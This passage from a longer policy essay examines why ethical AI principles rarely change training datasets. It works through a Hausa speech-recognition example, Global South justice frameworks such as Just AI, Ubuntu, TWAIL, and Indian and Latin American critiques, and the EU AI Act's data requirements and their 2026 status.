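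A text for 193 countries cannot realistically name Sokoto, so someone closer to the service has to choose the population. If the agency can afford another 100 hours of recordings, it could record Sokoto Hausa or start a small collection in Kanuri, the main language around Maiduguri in the north-east. Fairness is a good argument for either. UNESCO's members acknowledged that values can conflict and recommended assessing each case in context, which leaves the decision with the agency.

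### Groups that a metric can't register

An engineer might hope that a fairness metric would reveal the problem even if nobody had named the population. Most such metrics compare groups that are already in the test data, so they can't. Word error rate (WER) is the usual measure for speech recognition:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words the speaker said

A simple fairness metric is the gap between the highest and lowest group WERs. Suppose the company tests its model on 1,000 recordings of equal length and accepts a gap of up to five percentage points.

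| Group | Recordings in the test | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kano men | 600 | 12% |
| Kano women | 400 | 14% |
| Sokoto callers | 0 | 38%, but nobody measures it |

The company reports a gap of two points and an overall error rate of 12.8%, and the model passes. The true gap is 26 points. If Sokoto callers make 30% of the calls, the service gets about one word in five wrong instead of the reported one in eight.

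Adding Sokoto recordings to the test doesn't help unless somebody labels where the speakers come from. Suppose the company records only each speaker's gender, and a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women now come from Sokoto. The error rate rises to 14.6% for men and 16.4% for women, but the gap between them falls from 2 points to 1.8, so the same model looks slightly fairer.

In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) suggest that this blind spot may be a greater problem than gaps in training data because it is harder to detect. They reviewed 32 papers on new datasets and benchmarks from a leading 2022 conference. About a third built on existing datasets and about a third collected data from the web. Both methods let majority groups dominate the results.

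They recommend deciding what and whom the data should represent before any testing. In their example, a random sample of posts for testing a Portuguese hate speech detector would come overwhelmingly from Brazil, where "bicha" is a slur, although in Portugal it also means a queue. The amount of test material each community needs depends on how differently it uses the language, not on its population. By this reasoning, Sokoto might need as many test recordings as Kano even if far fewer of the callers live there.

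The gap between groups is a good measure once someone has chosen the groups and recorded enough people from each. Countries can do this themselves. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's scientific panel on AI noted in November 2026 that test sets made with native speakers let a country check how systems perform in its own languages.

### Documents that nobody has to write

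The agency could learn of a problem from written documentation, without running a test. In 2018, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In it, the makers would explain why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, and which uses it does and doesn't suit. In the same year, the linguist Emily Bender and the design researcher Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which record the variety of the language and describe the speakers and annotators.

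A datasheet for the Hausa recordings might contain the line "read speech from 210 volunteers in Kano, most under 30, collected for research on dictation". An official who read it would know to worry that the system might misunderstand a grandmother calling from a village near Sokoto.

Writing a datasheet is usually voluntary, though some laws now require some of the same information. The companies in Wan and colleagues' transparency index generally disclosed little about their data. Later users can also ignore the intended uses that a datasheet describes. The line about dictation would not stop the London company from training a health service on the recordings.

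Documentation has the most effect when somebody with power over the project asks to see it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the European Union that draws on evidence from four African countries, recommends that they demonstrate readiness with records rather than policy statements alone. These records include risk assessments, test results and a history of changes to the system. The agency could refuse to sign a contract for the phone line until it had these records, along with a datasheet.

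### Explanations that users can't obtain

UNESCO's members also agreed that people should be able to ask for the reasons behind a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a staff member who can correct it. To do so, a mother calling about a feverish child would first have to realise that software had misheard her, then find out who ran it and explain the mistake, perhaps in English.

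In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) argue that principles such as openness and explainability assume levels of access and agency that are common only in the Global North. They retell a case in which herders in Kiambu County, Kenya, used an American image model to spot malnourished cattle. Its developers had trained it on heavier Western breeds such as Holstein and Angus, so it repeatedly classed healthy but leaner Boran and Sahiwal cattle as underfed. A developer who could inspect the model might have explained the error. The herders did not know which breeds the model had learned from, and they stopped trusting it.

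Large companies often keep their policy and responsible-AI staff at headquarters, commonly in the United States, while regional offices handle sales and operations. A complaint from a user in Nairobi may therefore reach someone who has no authority over the model.

Even people who know what has gone wrong can spend months fixing it. *Ordinary Ethics of Governing AI* (Singh, 2024) describes an Indian woman, Yogita, who could not register her marriage because the computer system required a number from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, even though the law did not. She visited the office many times and involved a lawyer before officials typed dots in place of the digits. Singh calls such effort "backend work" and observes that it falls on the people a system fails.

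Openness can also help less than its supporters expect. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, wanted to use Bible-related texts that anyone could read online in more than 300 languages. According to Anthony and colleagues, the network ran into copyright restrictions when it asked for formal access.

These principles can still help callers indirectly. A university department in Kano or a radio station in Sokoto could test an open model on behalf of listeners who will never read a technical document, and publicise the results. The developer would have to publish material with such testers in mind, and somebody would have to pay the testers.

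### Who wrote the principles

Some critics trace these failures to who wrote the guidelines. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies.

The imbalance persisted as the number of documents grew. *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* (Roche, Wall and Lewis, 2022) describes a later survey of 200 guidelines, less than 5% of which came from South America, Africa and Oceania combined. The most common principles were transparency, reliability, accountability, privacy and fairness, much as in earlier surveys. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics and governance, of which 58% came from Europe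 and North America. Such surveys tend to miss documents in languages the researchers don't search in, so the true imbalance may be somewhat smaller.

Who writes ethical principles probably affects which harms get attention, and African, Indian and Latin American writers have proposed frameworks that put justice first. But authorship doesn't explain why the principles fail to change dataset decisions. States from every region adopted the UNESCO text, which mentions multilingualism, rural areas and the needs of poorer countries many times. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Latin American and Caribbean governments expressly aligned themselves with its principles in their Santiago Declaration. Yet the text contains no test of fairness and no penalty, and a more representative group of drafters would still have had to add both to change those decisions.

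### Whether readiness assessments changed any dataset

UNESCO built a tool for putting the Recommendation into practice, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), which is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, education, economy and infrastructure. A consultant or research organisation completes it with a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups, and UNESCO then helps draw up a plan for the country.

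The questions closest to training data are whether online content and data are available to train AI in all of the country's official languages and in its indigenous languages. For Hausa, the answer would be yes, because it has news sites and a Wikipedia, and it would still be yes if every recording came from Kano. Other questions cover whether the government has a special approval process for buying AI and whether courts can demand information about how a system works. The answers describe a country's institutions, not any particular dataset. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) similarly classes the method as a diagnostic process for a country, not a fixed rubric for comparing policies. UNESCO has a separate tool for individual AI systems, the Ethical Impact Assessment.

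Evidence that a readiness assessment has changed a training dataset is hard to find. In a submission to a UN commission, UNESCO (2025) reported that assessments were under way in more than 70 countries and described their findings. The finding closest to a dataset problem came from Senegal, where farming tools and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas failed in rural areas and in local languages. UNESCO concluded that datasets should cover more regions, groups and languages, but it did not name the Senegalese tools or describe anyone retraining them.

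Chile offers the best evidence of an effect on policy. It was the first country to complete the assessment, after workshops with 300 people. According to Indice Latam's *RAM Methodology*, Chile's updated national AI policy incorporated all the recommendations, and the findings informed an AI bill the government sent to Congress in May 2024. Much of this account comes from the science minister and a founder of the consultancy that ran the assessment, who both had reason to praise it. Still, the revised policy and the bill are concrete results, and they could eventually lead to duties that apply to datasets.

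More recent assessments have had less time to produce results. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* says that India's assessment, published at a summit in early 2026, drew on consultations with over 600 people and examined governance, the workforce and infrastructure. UNESCO has also launched a report on Nigeria. Mike's *Nigeria Eyes African Leadership in Ethical AI as UNESCO Unveils Readiness Report* describes it as the first comprehensive assessment of the country's preparedness.

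Nigeria launched N-ATLAS, a language model for Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, in 2025, according to Nairametrics' *Funding gap threatens Nigeria's AI growth despite strong implementation* (2025). Building the model must have required assembling data in those languages, but no evidence connects that work to the readiness assessment.

In Tanzania, a practical failure seems to have prompted a new dataset. The government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair, and over 95% of the country's roads are partially paved dirt roads. Anthony and colleagues report that existing models, trained on smooth American and European roads, did badly. The government and a group of researchers then labelled pictures of Tanzanian roads by hand and trained a model from scratch. The government had a budget, a task and a product that visibly didn't work, and these may have mattered more than any ethical principle.

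UNESCO promised in 2021 to develop a method for evaluating whether AI ethics policies work. A good study would compare the datasets in use before and after an assessment. UNESCO may find this difficult. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2026) reviewed the agency as a whole and found that it did not yet systematically use its evaluation findings in planning.

### What critics and defenders disagree about

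The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt gave the best-known version of the critics' argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, which are also vague. Mittelstadt argued that those principles work in medicine because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a legal duty to do so, draw on a long professional tradition and tested ways of applying principles to cases, and can be disciplined by professional bodies. AI developers have little of this. An engineer who leaves out Sokoto speech, for example, risks nothing comparable to a doctor losing her licence for harming patients.

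If Mittelstadt is right, rewriting the principles more precisely would clarify what is required and perhaps how to test for it, but institutions would still have to establish who is responsible and what happens if they fail. Roche and colleagues quote another ethicist, Thilo Hagendorff, who similarly writes that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims".

Critics who allege "ethics washing" go further, arguing that companies and governments promote principles to look responsible and delay binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against guidelines he had helped write for the European Commission. His task was to draft "red lines", or uses of AI that should never be allowed, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. After industry members of the drafting group objected, the published version listed only "critical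 concerns".

Defenders reply that principles often come before law. UNESCO's members expected that norms could "mature into best practices, laws and regulations", and Singh notes that regulators often use principles as a starting point. The later history of Metzinger's guidelines supports both sides. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the guidelines and bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, but it exempts military systems, so it does nothing about autonomous weapons. The guidelines did not prevent a law, though nobody can say whether one would have come sooner without them.

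Principles also give campaigners a standard that governments have already accepted. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) matches UNESCO's principles with indicators, including one for fairness and non-discrimination. In Nigeria, Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* publicised an international finding that many governments invest heavily in AI without strong enough safeguards against discrimination. This pressure falls on governments, so it could change a dataset only through whatever rules they later adopt.

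Progress in putting ethical principles into practice has been slower than some people expected. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) described "tremendous progress in operationalizing those principles". Five years later, a deputy head of UNESCO opened its AI ethics forum in Riyadh by promising to explore how to turn principles into practice, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

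A purchaser can act before the forum answers. The Nigerian health agency could require a word error rate of at most 20% for callers from Kano and, separately, for callers from Sokoto. It would record 500 people in each place for the test and keep those recordings from the company. If the model failed, the company would pay for more training speech, and the agency would withhold the last third of the company's fee until the model passed. A ceiling for each group is safer than a limit on the gap between them, because the company could meet a gap limit by making the Kano transcripts worse.

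UNESCO's fairness principle would give the agency in that contract a reason to separate the results by language group. If the company complained about the cost, the agency could also point to a text that Nigeria has adopted. But the groups, the 20%, the recordings and the withheld fee would all have to come from the agency. Principles are therefore not enough to change a dataset, but they can help someone who has the money or authority to insist on a change.

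## African, Indian and Latin American proposals for judging AI

Under UNESCO's fairness principle, the Nigerian health agency had to work out for itself what to ask about the training data. Scholars in Africa, India and Latin America have proposed questions to ask. Most of these scholars think that comparing error rates between groups comes too late, because by then someone has already decided what to build and whose data to use.

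### Justice and fairness in the Just AI Framework

*RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, by Pria Chetty and Araba Sey, sets out nine connected inquiries for policymakers, developers and researchers. Chetty and Sey lead Research ICT Africa, which launched the framework in October 2025. The inquiries cover topics including structural inequality, data justice, economic justice, democratic governance and environmental sustainability. Researchers also use the framework to examine human rights and relational ethics, which means judging a system by how it affects relations between people.

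Research ICT Africa bases its *Africa Just AI Lab* partly on the finding that AI systems extract value from African people and countries without giving them benefit, input or control in return. This is too general, because Penda's clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors with OpenAI's model. The point about control is stronger, since Penda could write the model's instructions but did not choose its training data.

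Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness*, an essay by Kola Ijasan, explains how justice differs from fairness. Judging a system's fairness means asking whether it treats similar cases alike and how much measurable bias it has. Judging whether it is just also means asking who owns the infrastructure, controls the data and captures the value, and whether the system should have been built in that form at all. Gentech News' *Research ICT Africa Develops Just AI Framework for Africa* quotes Chetty as saying that justice demands "redress of historical harms and inequities".

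Credit scoring shows why the difference matters. Lenders train their models on past loans, and Research ICT Africa's *What does Just AI look like in practice?* (2026) points out that formal lenders excluded many people for decades, especially rural women. Suppose a lender's records cover 9,000 men and 300 rural women, and its model would have rejected 10% of the good borrowers in each group, so it passes a common fairness test. If loan officers lent to rural women only when they owned land or drew a salary, the records contain nothing about market traders who had neither. An official concerned with justice would ask why the records include only 300 women. She might then require the lender to make some small loans outside its usual criteria to find out who repays.

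One objection is that the nine inquiries can conflict. A new data centre in Kenya might keep income in the country while using water that farmers need. Somebody then has to choose between economic justice and sustainability, because the framework can only show the choice, not make it.

Chetty would probably reply that institutions have to turn the answers into duties. In Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI*, she proposes treating algorithms that allocate welfare, guide policing or decide access to credit as "administrative action". Officials would then have to meet existing standards of legality, reasonableness and procedural fairness. This suits a welfare ministry better than a private bank, whose lending decisions administrative law doesn't usually cover. According to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), she also wants human rights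 obligations in the technical specifications that product teams already write, because a product can comply with the law where its makers designed it and still fail the people who receive it.

Dube (2026), in *Procurement as a justice failure*, applies the framework to government purchasing, asking who benefits from a contract, who carries the risk, whose knowledge counts and who ends up in control. Buyers favour large firms with long track records and bundle many services into one contract, which shuts out small African companies. A ministry could instead tender the collection of speech data separately from the software, so that a small firm in Bulawayo could bid. The ministry would still have to test the recordings, since a local firm can also leave out a dialect.

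### What the conference papers add

Research ICT Africa's *AI governance grounded in justice* introduces 18 papers from the institute's 2026 conference in Johannesburg, all of which apply the framework. One, by Melissa Omino, Leonida Mutuku, Mark Irura and Loise Mboo, discusses a proposed Kenya Language Corpus. Kenyans already supply language data through online platforms, often for very little pay, to train models they will never own and may never use. The corpus would be publicly funded, and language communities would hold rights in the data.

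The harder design problem is how to keep the corpus going for decades without letting a government shut it down or a company take control of it. An error rate for Kikuyu speech can't show who can close the corpus, which may matter as much as accuracy to the people who depend on it.

Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026) reports that a second paper demonstrated how residents can correct biases in AI-generated geographical datasets. For example, software that reads satellite images might merge closely packed tin-roofed houses into one building, and residents could separate them. Of the conference papers, this one comes closest to a test an official could run, because she could count the known buildings missing from the map before and after residents correct it.

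Another paper looked for lessons in community savings associations, whose members pool their money and have long had to work out how to trust each other and make decisions together. These groups have a legitimacy that imported rules often lack. However, their members usually know each other, whereas a speech dataset may have thousands of contributors who never meet.

Jonas Kgomo proposed a "Redress Clause" for harms that appear late, such as a misdiagnosis that nobody notices for twenty years. Applying such a clause to data would require developers to keep records of a model's training data for at least that long.

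### Five priorities for Southern Africa

Achancho and colleagues used the framework to set priorities for the Southern African Development Community, a bloc of 16 states. They ask governments to:

- strengthen accountability and oversight;
- improve coordination between institutions;
- treat language inclusion as a strategic priority;
- involve companies, researchers and affected communities in governance;
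- invest in digital sovereignty, through local skills, infrastructure and governance systems.

Coordination determines who may examine a dataset. Conference participants worried that data protection authorities were becoming AI regulators by default, although their mandates mainly cover personal data. A collection of cassava photographs may contain no personal data, so if a harvest forecast trained on it misled farmers, such an authority might have no power to investigate.

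Simbarashe Knox Kaneunyenye, one of the Fellows, told Research ICT Africa that the continent faces linguistic extinction without models that handle Chichewa or Lingala. Both languages have many millions of speakers, so neither is about to disappear. A more immediate risk is that their speakers will have to use English or French to get services.

Sovereignty costs money, and at the conference Sally Ncube warned that African AI strategies are repeatedly limited by the clause "subject to availability of funding". Research ICT Africa's *2026 Just AI Conference* states that Canadian, Swedish and British agencies jointly fund the programme to which the conference belongs, so the research itself depends on foreign donors. That doesn't weaken the argument for sovereignty, but those agencies could end the research by cutting their budgets.

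### Ubuntu and consent

Ubuntu is a Southern African ethical tradition often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi applied it to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He argued that Western thinkers have long treated rationality as the essence of personhood and used this standard to deny full personhood to women and colonised peoples. In his view, AI's builders inherited the same standard. If personhood comes from relationships, an AI system can be unethical because it damages those relationships or concentrates power, even when it classifies every individual correctly.

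Ubuntu also affects how to judge consent, which data protection law usually treats as a matter for each individual. In 2010, geneticists published the genomes of several San men from Namibia, who had each agreed to take part. San leaders objected that nobody had asked them, although the results described the San as a people. In 2017, San organisations in South Africa issued a code of research ethics that requires researchers to go through community leaders first. A recording of a healer explaining her community's remedies raises the same issue. Under Ubuntu, a dataset should be judged by whether the people it describes as a group had a way to agree, refuse and share in the benefit.

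Critics object that Ubuntu is too general to decide cases. The Nigerian health agency can learn from it to care about all its callers, but not whether to spend its recording budget on Sokoto Hausa or on Kanuri. In *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is a Country, 2026), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke add that Ubuntu can become a romantic vocabulary that offers only symbolic redress for past wrongs.

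One good reply is that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2007) restated Ubuntu as the principle that an act is right insofar as it promotes shared identity among people grounded on good will. Another is that courts have used it. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges cited Ubuntu, though the main judgment relied on the constitutional ban on cruel punishment. This suggests that Ubuntu can help interpret an existing constitutional right, but it is less useful to an official who has to divide a budget between two languages.

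A more serious problem is who speaks for the community. Elders might agree to recordings of women's health conversations that the women themselves would refuse. A sensible rule would require the community's consent as well as each person's, so that either could say no. Mhlambi's contrast with Western thought needs some care, because Western feminists, too, have argued for decades that people's choices depend on their relationships. *The Philosophical Foundation of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) draws a similar contrast between Ubuntu's concern for communal well-being and Euro-Western paradigms that often put individual rights or utility first.

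### Inclusion in a process others designed

Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) is a school of legal scholars who argue that international law developed partly to serve colonial rule and still maintains unequal relations between formally equal states. Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, extend this argument to AI. They compare African states that must adapt to AI rules written in Brussels or Washington with colonies that received legal codes from abroad. They also argue that investment treaties protect foreign companies and limit what host governments can regulate, so data leave a country on much the same terms as its minerals once did.

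They want international law to recognise data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its data and the income from it. They also want more cooperation among African countries, and legal scholarship that challenges the idea that technology is neutral. They ask whether the country a dataset came from could have refused or changed the terms.

The treaty argument needs better evidence. Mudeyi and Effoduh give no example of an investor using a treaty to defeat a data protection law, and they themselves cite a Nigerian rule that certain data must stay in the country. Treaties may still deter governments from passing such laws, which would be hard to document.

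TWAIL's criteria can also lead to conflicting judgments. Mudeyi and Effoduh call the African Union's AI strategy "an act of defiance against digital coloniality". A year later, Effoduh's *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (2026) analysed the same strategy and argued that African frameworks translate foreign models with little adaptation to local legal traditions. A document can have defiant aims and borrowed contents, but an official would struggle to use these judgments to decide whether a data policy was acceptable.

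*At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a "paradox of participation", in which organisers include people from previously excluded countries in the right proportions, but resources and decision-making power stay where they were. The India AI Impact Summit of 2026 fits this description fairly well. Research ICT Africa credits wider participation with moving development priorities up the summit's agenda, but reports that civil society and academics still had limited influence over decisions.

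Png proposes three roles for people from the Global South. They can challenge governance arrangements that exclude them. They can contribute expertise on how risks arise locally, including the history behind them. They can offer alternatives, such as cooperation between Southern countries or shared control of governance.

For a dataset, the timing of participation matters most. If a company decides what its model will predict before inviting Malawian nurses to comment on the labels, the nurses can improve the labels but can't object that the model predicts the wrong thing. The developers of the Latin American child-welfare system considered five outcomes before choosing separation from the family. Parents and social workers would have had the most influence while the developers were still choosing. An official could ask the organisers of any consultation to list what participants proposed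 and which decisions changed as a result.

*CommonLID* supports the view that late or limited inclusion is still useful, since speakers of many languages helped build a test set that others can now use. Png objects to treating attendance as proof of influence, but does not advise people to stay away. Png points out that Southern governments have influenced global norms before, especially during decolonisation.

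### Caste and missing records in India

Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google made the best-known Indian argument in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). They interviewed 36 experts on India and examined how organisations there were using AI. They concluded that most fairness research assumes conditions common in the United States, where researchers have familiar categories such as race, fairly complete data and institutions that hear complaints.

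In India, caste and religion can matter as much as race does in America, and a metric that compares only racial groups misses them. Data about individuals is also less reliable. About half of Indians were offline at the time, many of them women or villagers. Women often share a phone with their families, so a lender's software may treat four people's calls and purchases as one woman's. User reports can also have a class bias. Middle-class users of a safety app tended to mark neighbourhoods of Muslims and Dalits (members of castes once called "untouchable") as unsafe, which could bring more police there. Many of the people harmed by such errors have no realistic way to contest them.

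Later researchers have shown that replacing race with caste in American metrics partly works as a remedy. Shaily Bhatt and colleagues (2022) built tests for Indian stereotypes about region and religion. Khyati Khandelwal and colleagues, in *Indian-BhED*, found that most of the language models they tested strongly favoured stereotypes about caste and religion, more so than about gender and race. When MIT Technology Review tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on caste questions from that dataset in 2025, the model chose the stereotyped answer about three-quarters of the time.

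These tests measure what a model writes. Checking whether a lender's model wrongly rejects Dalit borrowers is harder, because the lender would have to know each borrower's caste. Surnames are an unreliable guide, and a file that recorded caste could be used to discriminate. India last published a full national caste count in 1931, so there is no recent baseline for deciding whether a dataset has too few Dalits. Caste labels also would not show which of the four people who share a phone produced its data.

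Sambasivan and colleagues also suggested that Indian fairness research could learn from India's reservations, the quotas in education and public jobs for historically excluded castes. Reservations treat people unequally to repair past exclusion, much as Chetty's idea of justice requires. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian non-profit, runs a programme, also called Just AI, that likewise traces biased technology to hierarchies of caste, class, gender and language.

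### Data colonialism and feminist AI in Latin America

Nick Couldry, a British sociologist, and Ulises Mejias, a media scholar from Mexico, developed the theory of data colonialism. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they argued that companies now turn human life into data and use it as raw material, taking it much as colonisers took land. They say this happens to people in the Global North as well as the Global South.

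Paola Ricaurte, who works at a Mexican university, grounded the idea more firmly in Latin American thought the same year. She drew on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, whose concept of the "coloniality of power" describes racial hierarchies and ways of ranking knowledge that outlasted colonial rule. Ricaurte questioned the assumptions that data reflect reality, that analysing them produces the most valuable knowledge and that the results lead to better decisions. Her argument raises the question of whether a part of life should have become data at all, which no fairness metric can address.

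Some people find the comparison with colonialism excessive, because colonisers killed and enslaved millions, and because a patient in Santiago still has her medical record after a company copies it. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing how the two systems appropriate resources on a vast scale, not their violence. This answers the objection about violence better than the one about copying. The patient's loss is harder to define than the loss of land, and may only be the chance to bargain over how others use her record.

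Latin American feminists have examined consent more closely. *Artificial intelligence and consent* (2021), by Joana Varon from Brazil and Paz Peña from Chile, applies to data the long-standing feminist argument that a "yes" to sex counts only if the person was free to say no. On this view, a mother who ticks a box because she needs a benefit has not consented to the use of her data.

One of their cases is a system in the Argentine province of Salta, developed with Microsoft. In 2018 the governor said on television that it could predict which girls would become pregnant five or six years later. The data came from poor neighbourhoods and described the girls, but included little about the men and boys who might make them pregnant. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the developers had tested the model partly on near-copies of its training records, which inflated its measured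 accuracy. They also pointed out that records of past and current pregnancies were the wrong data for predicting pregnancies years ahead.

Feminist AI work in the region also includes building tools. DataGénero, an Argentine group, developed AymurAI, which helps court staff extract information about gender-based violence from rulings and remove people's names. It doesn't predict anything about individual women, and staff check what it extracts.

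AymurAI also shows a limit of the consent argument. A court could hardly ask every party to an old case for permission, and if it did, the women with the most to fear might refuse, leaving their cases out of the statistics. The project relies instead on anonymity and a narrow purpose. Voluntary consent is a better standard for systems that make decisions about the person who gave the data.

### Where the proposals conflict

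These proposals share much of their vocabulary. *African Data Ethics* (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025) draws on 50 documents to derive six principles, including challenging unequal power and asserting control over data. It compares these principles with seven other frameworks and finds that the frameworks cover similar concepts but interpret them differently.

An example makes the disagreements clearer. Suppose Senegal's government wants 1,000 hours of everyday Wolof conversation to build a public speech service. Anyone worried that training data lacks Wolof would welcome this, but Ricaurte's readers might ask why private conversation should become data. A TWAIL scholar might be satisfied if Senegal kept control. Under Ubuntu, the government would also need the agreement of the communities it recorded. Varon and Peña would want each woman to be able to refuse, and to withdraw her recordings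 later, whatever her community had decided.

The table lists each proposal's question and one way an official could check the answer. Most of the proposals do not specify such a check.

| Proposal | Question for a dataset | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Just AI Framework | Who controls the data and profits from them? | Ownership and payment terms in the contract |
| Ubuntu | Did the community have a say? | A recorded decision by a body its members recognise |
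| TWAIL | Could the country have refused the terms? | Little at the level of one dataset |
| Png's roles | Could participants change the design? | Decisions that changed after consultation |
| Sambasivan and colleagues | Do the records match the people they seem to describe? | Household visits for a random sample of records |
| Feminist AI | Could a person refuse without losing anything? | Whether someone who refuses still gets the service |

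The last two proposals are the most useful to an official. She could visit 200 households and count how many phone records belong to one person, or apply for a benefit, decline to share her data and see what happens. TWAIL is better suited to treaty negotiators, and it can explain why a small country's official has so little power.

### Sovereignty as a shield for governments

A government that wants nobody to judge its AI can use any argument that outsiders should not judge it. Leaders in Singapore and Malaysia made a similar argument in the 1990s, when they said that "Asian values" put order and community ahead of Western civil liberties. The economist Amartya Sen replied that Asian traditions also contain arguments for freedom and tolerance, and that authoritarian leaders had no special authority to interpret them. A government could misuse Ubuntu in the same way by describing a critic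 of its surveillance cameras as a threat to social harmony.

Several advocates of sovereignty recognize that national control of AI may not protect people from their own governments and elites. Mudeyi and Effoduh write that AI surveillance in Africa and Asia serves domestic elites as well as foreign powers, and call for an approach centred on human rights. Nyamnjoh and Timcke warn in Africa Is a Country against assuming that the state will liberate people. They add that governments can declare authority over technology without having it, since many still rent foreign cloud services. Png notes that Indigenous peoples claim control over data about their own communities and lands, which can put them in conflict with the state that governs them.

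Data localisation can help or harm citizens. If a government requires companies to keep its citizens' messages on servers in the country, both local courts and the secret police can reach the data more easily. Moving the server also doesn't change whose language or records are in the dataset.

The wording of a cultural argument can make it harder to misuse. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, the African Union's strategy treats "risks to African values" as a separate category, which includes efforts that undermine human rights and democracy. A government that cited African values in the strategy to justify silencing critics would therefore be contradicting the strategy.

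A government may still have good reasons to turn outsiders away, since a foreign auditor might work for a competitor or take away sensitive records. Bovens's idea of a forum, a body to which the government must answer, helps distinguish a sound refusal from an evasive one. A ministry that withholds its child-welfare data from a foreign firm but gives the national audit office and a local university full access still has to answer to someone, whereas a ministry that refuses them too is avoiding scrutiny.

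## What binding law requires of training data, and whom it protects

A ministry can turn auditors away unless a law requires it to admit them. The most detailed law on training data is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as scoring borrowers or sorting emergency calls. It has separate rules for general-purpose models.

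### Data that suit the place of use

Article 10 of the Act requires the training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to be used. Suppose Bavaria's ambulance service bought call-sorting software trained only on calls from Hanover. Under paragraph 4, the service could complain to a regulator that the data ignored its callers' dialect. The Nigerian health agency had to write that requirement into its own contract.

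Providers must also examine "the formulation of assumptions" about what their data measure and represent. Developers like those of the Latin American child-welfare system would have to explain why separation from the family can be used as a proxy for harm, but they would owe that explanation to regulators, not to families.

Article 10 supplies much of what UNESCO's fairness principle lacked. The provider is responsible, a regulator can demand its documents, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But the requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" is still vague. It sets no numerical threshold, and the provider defines the intended use, so a company that describes its product as software for German hospitals needs no data from Portugal.

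*Article 42*, on the European Commission's website, requires regulators to presume that a system meets paragraph 4 if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where it is meant to be used. The benefit is small, because a provider must show nearly everything paragraph 4 already demands to earn the presumption. It may help the provider in a dispute, because the regulator would have to prove the data unsuitable. The presumption doesn't cover representativeness or checks for bias, which come under other paragraphs.

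If a company doesn't train a model, Article 10 applies only to its test data. A firm that only wrote instructions for someone else's model, as Penda did in Nairobi, might argue that this limit covers it too. Its customers' protection would then depend on how well it had tested the result.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 10 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The table shows the status of the Act's data provisions.

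| Provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias | In force |
| Public summary of training data for newer general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| The same summary for models already on sale before August 2025 | Due by August 2027 |
| Article 10 for listed uses, such as credit scoring | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
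| Article 10 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Starts on 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published only one standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard that explains what counts as "sufficiently" representative data.

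Systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. If a developer sells the first copy of a triage system to a private clinic in Lille in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 10. The exemption should matter less for products that developers often rebuild.

The permission to use sensitive data would help in cases like the child-welfare system, whose developers left out indigenous status. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to process such data under strict security if no other data would suffice, and requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias. For systems outside the high-risk class, it permits these bias checks but does not require them.

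### The public summary of training data

Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of what they trained on. The summary is meant partly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) suits them better than it suits a user who wants to know whether a model works in her language. Providers are asked to state which languages the data cover, "focusing in particular on EU official languages", and to give national, regional or demographic details of the data as a whole only where these are readily available.

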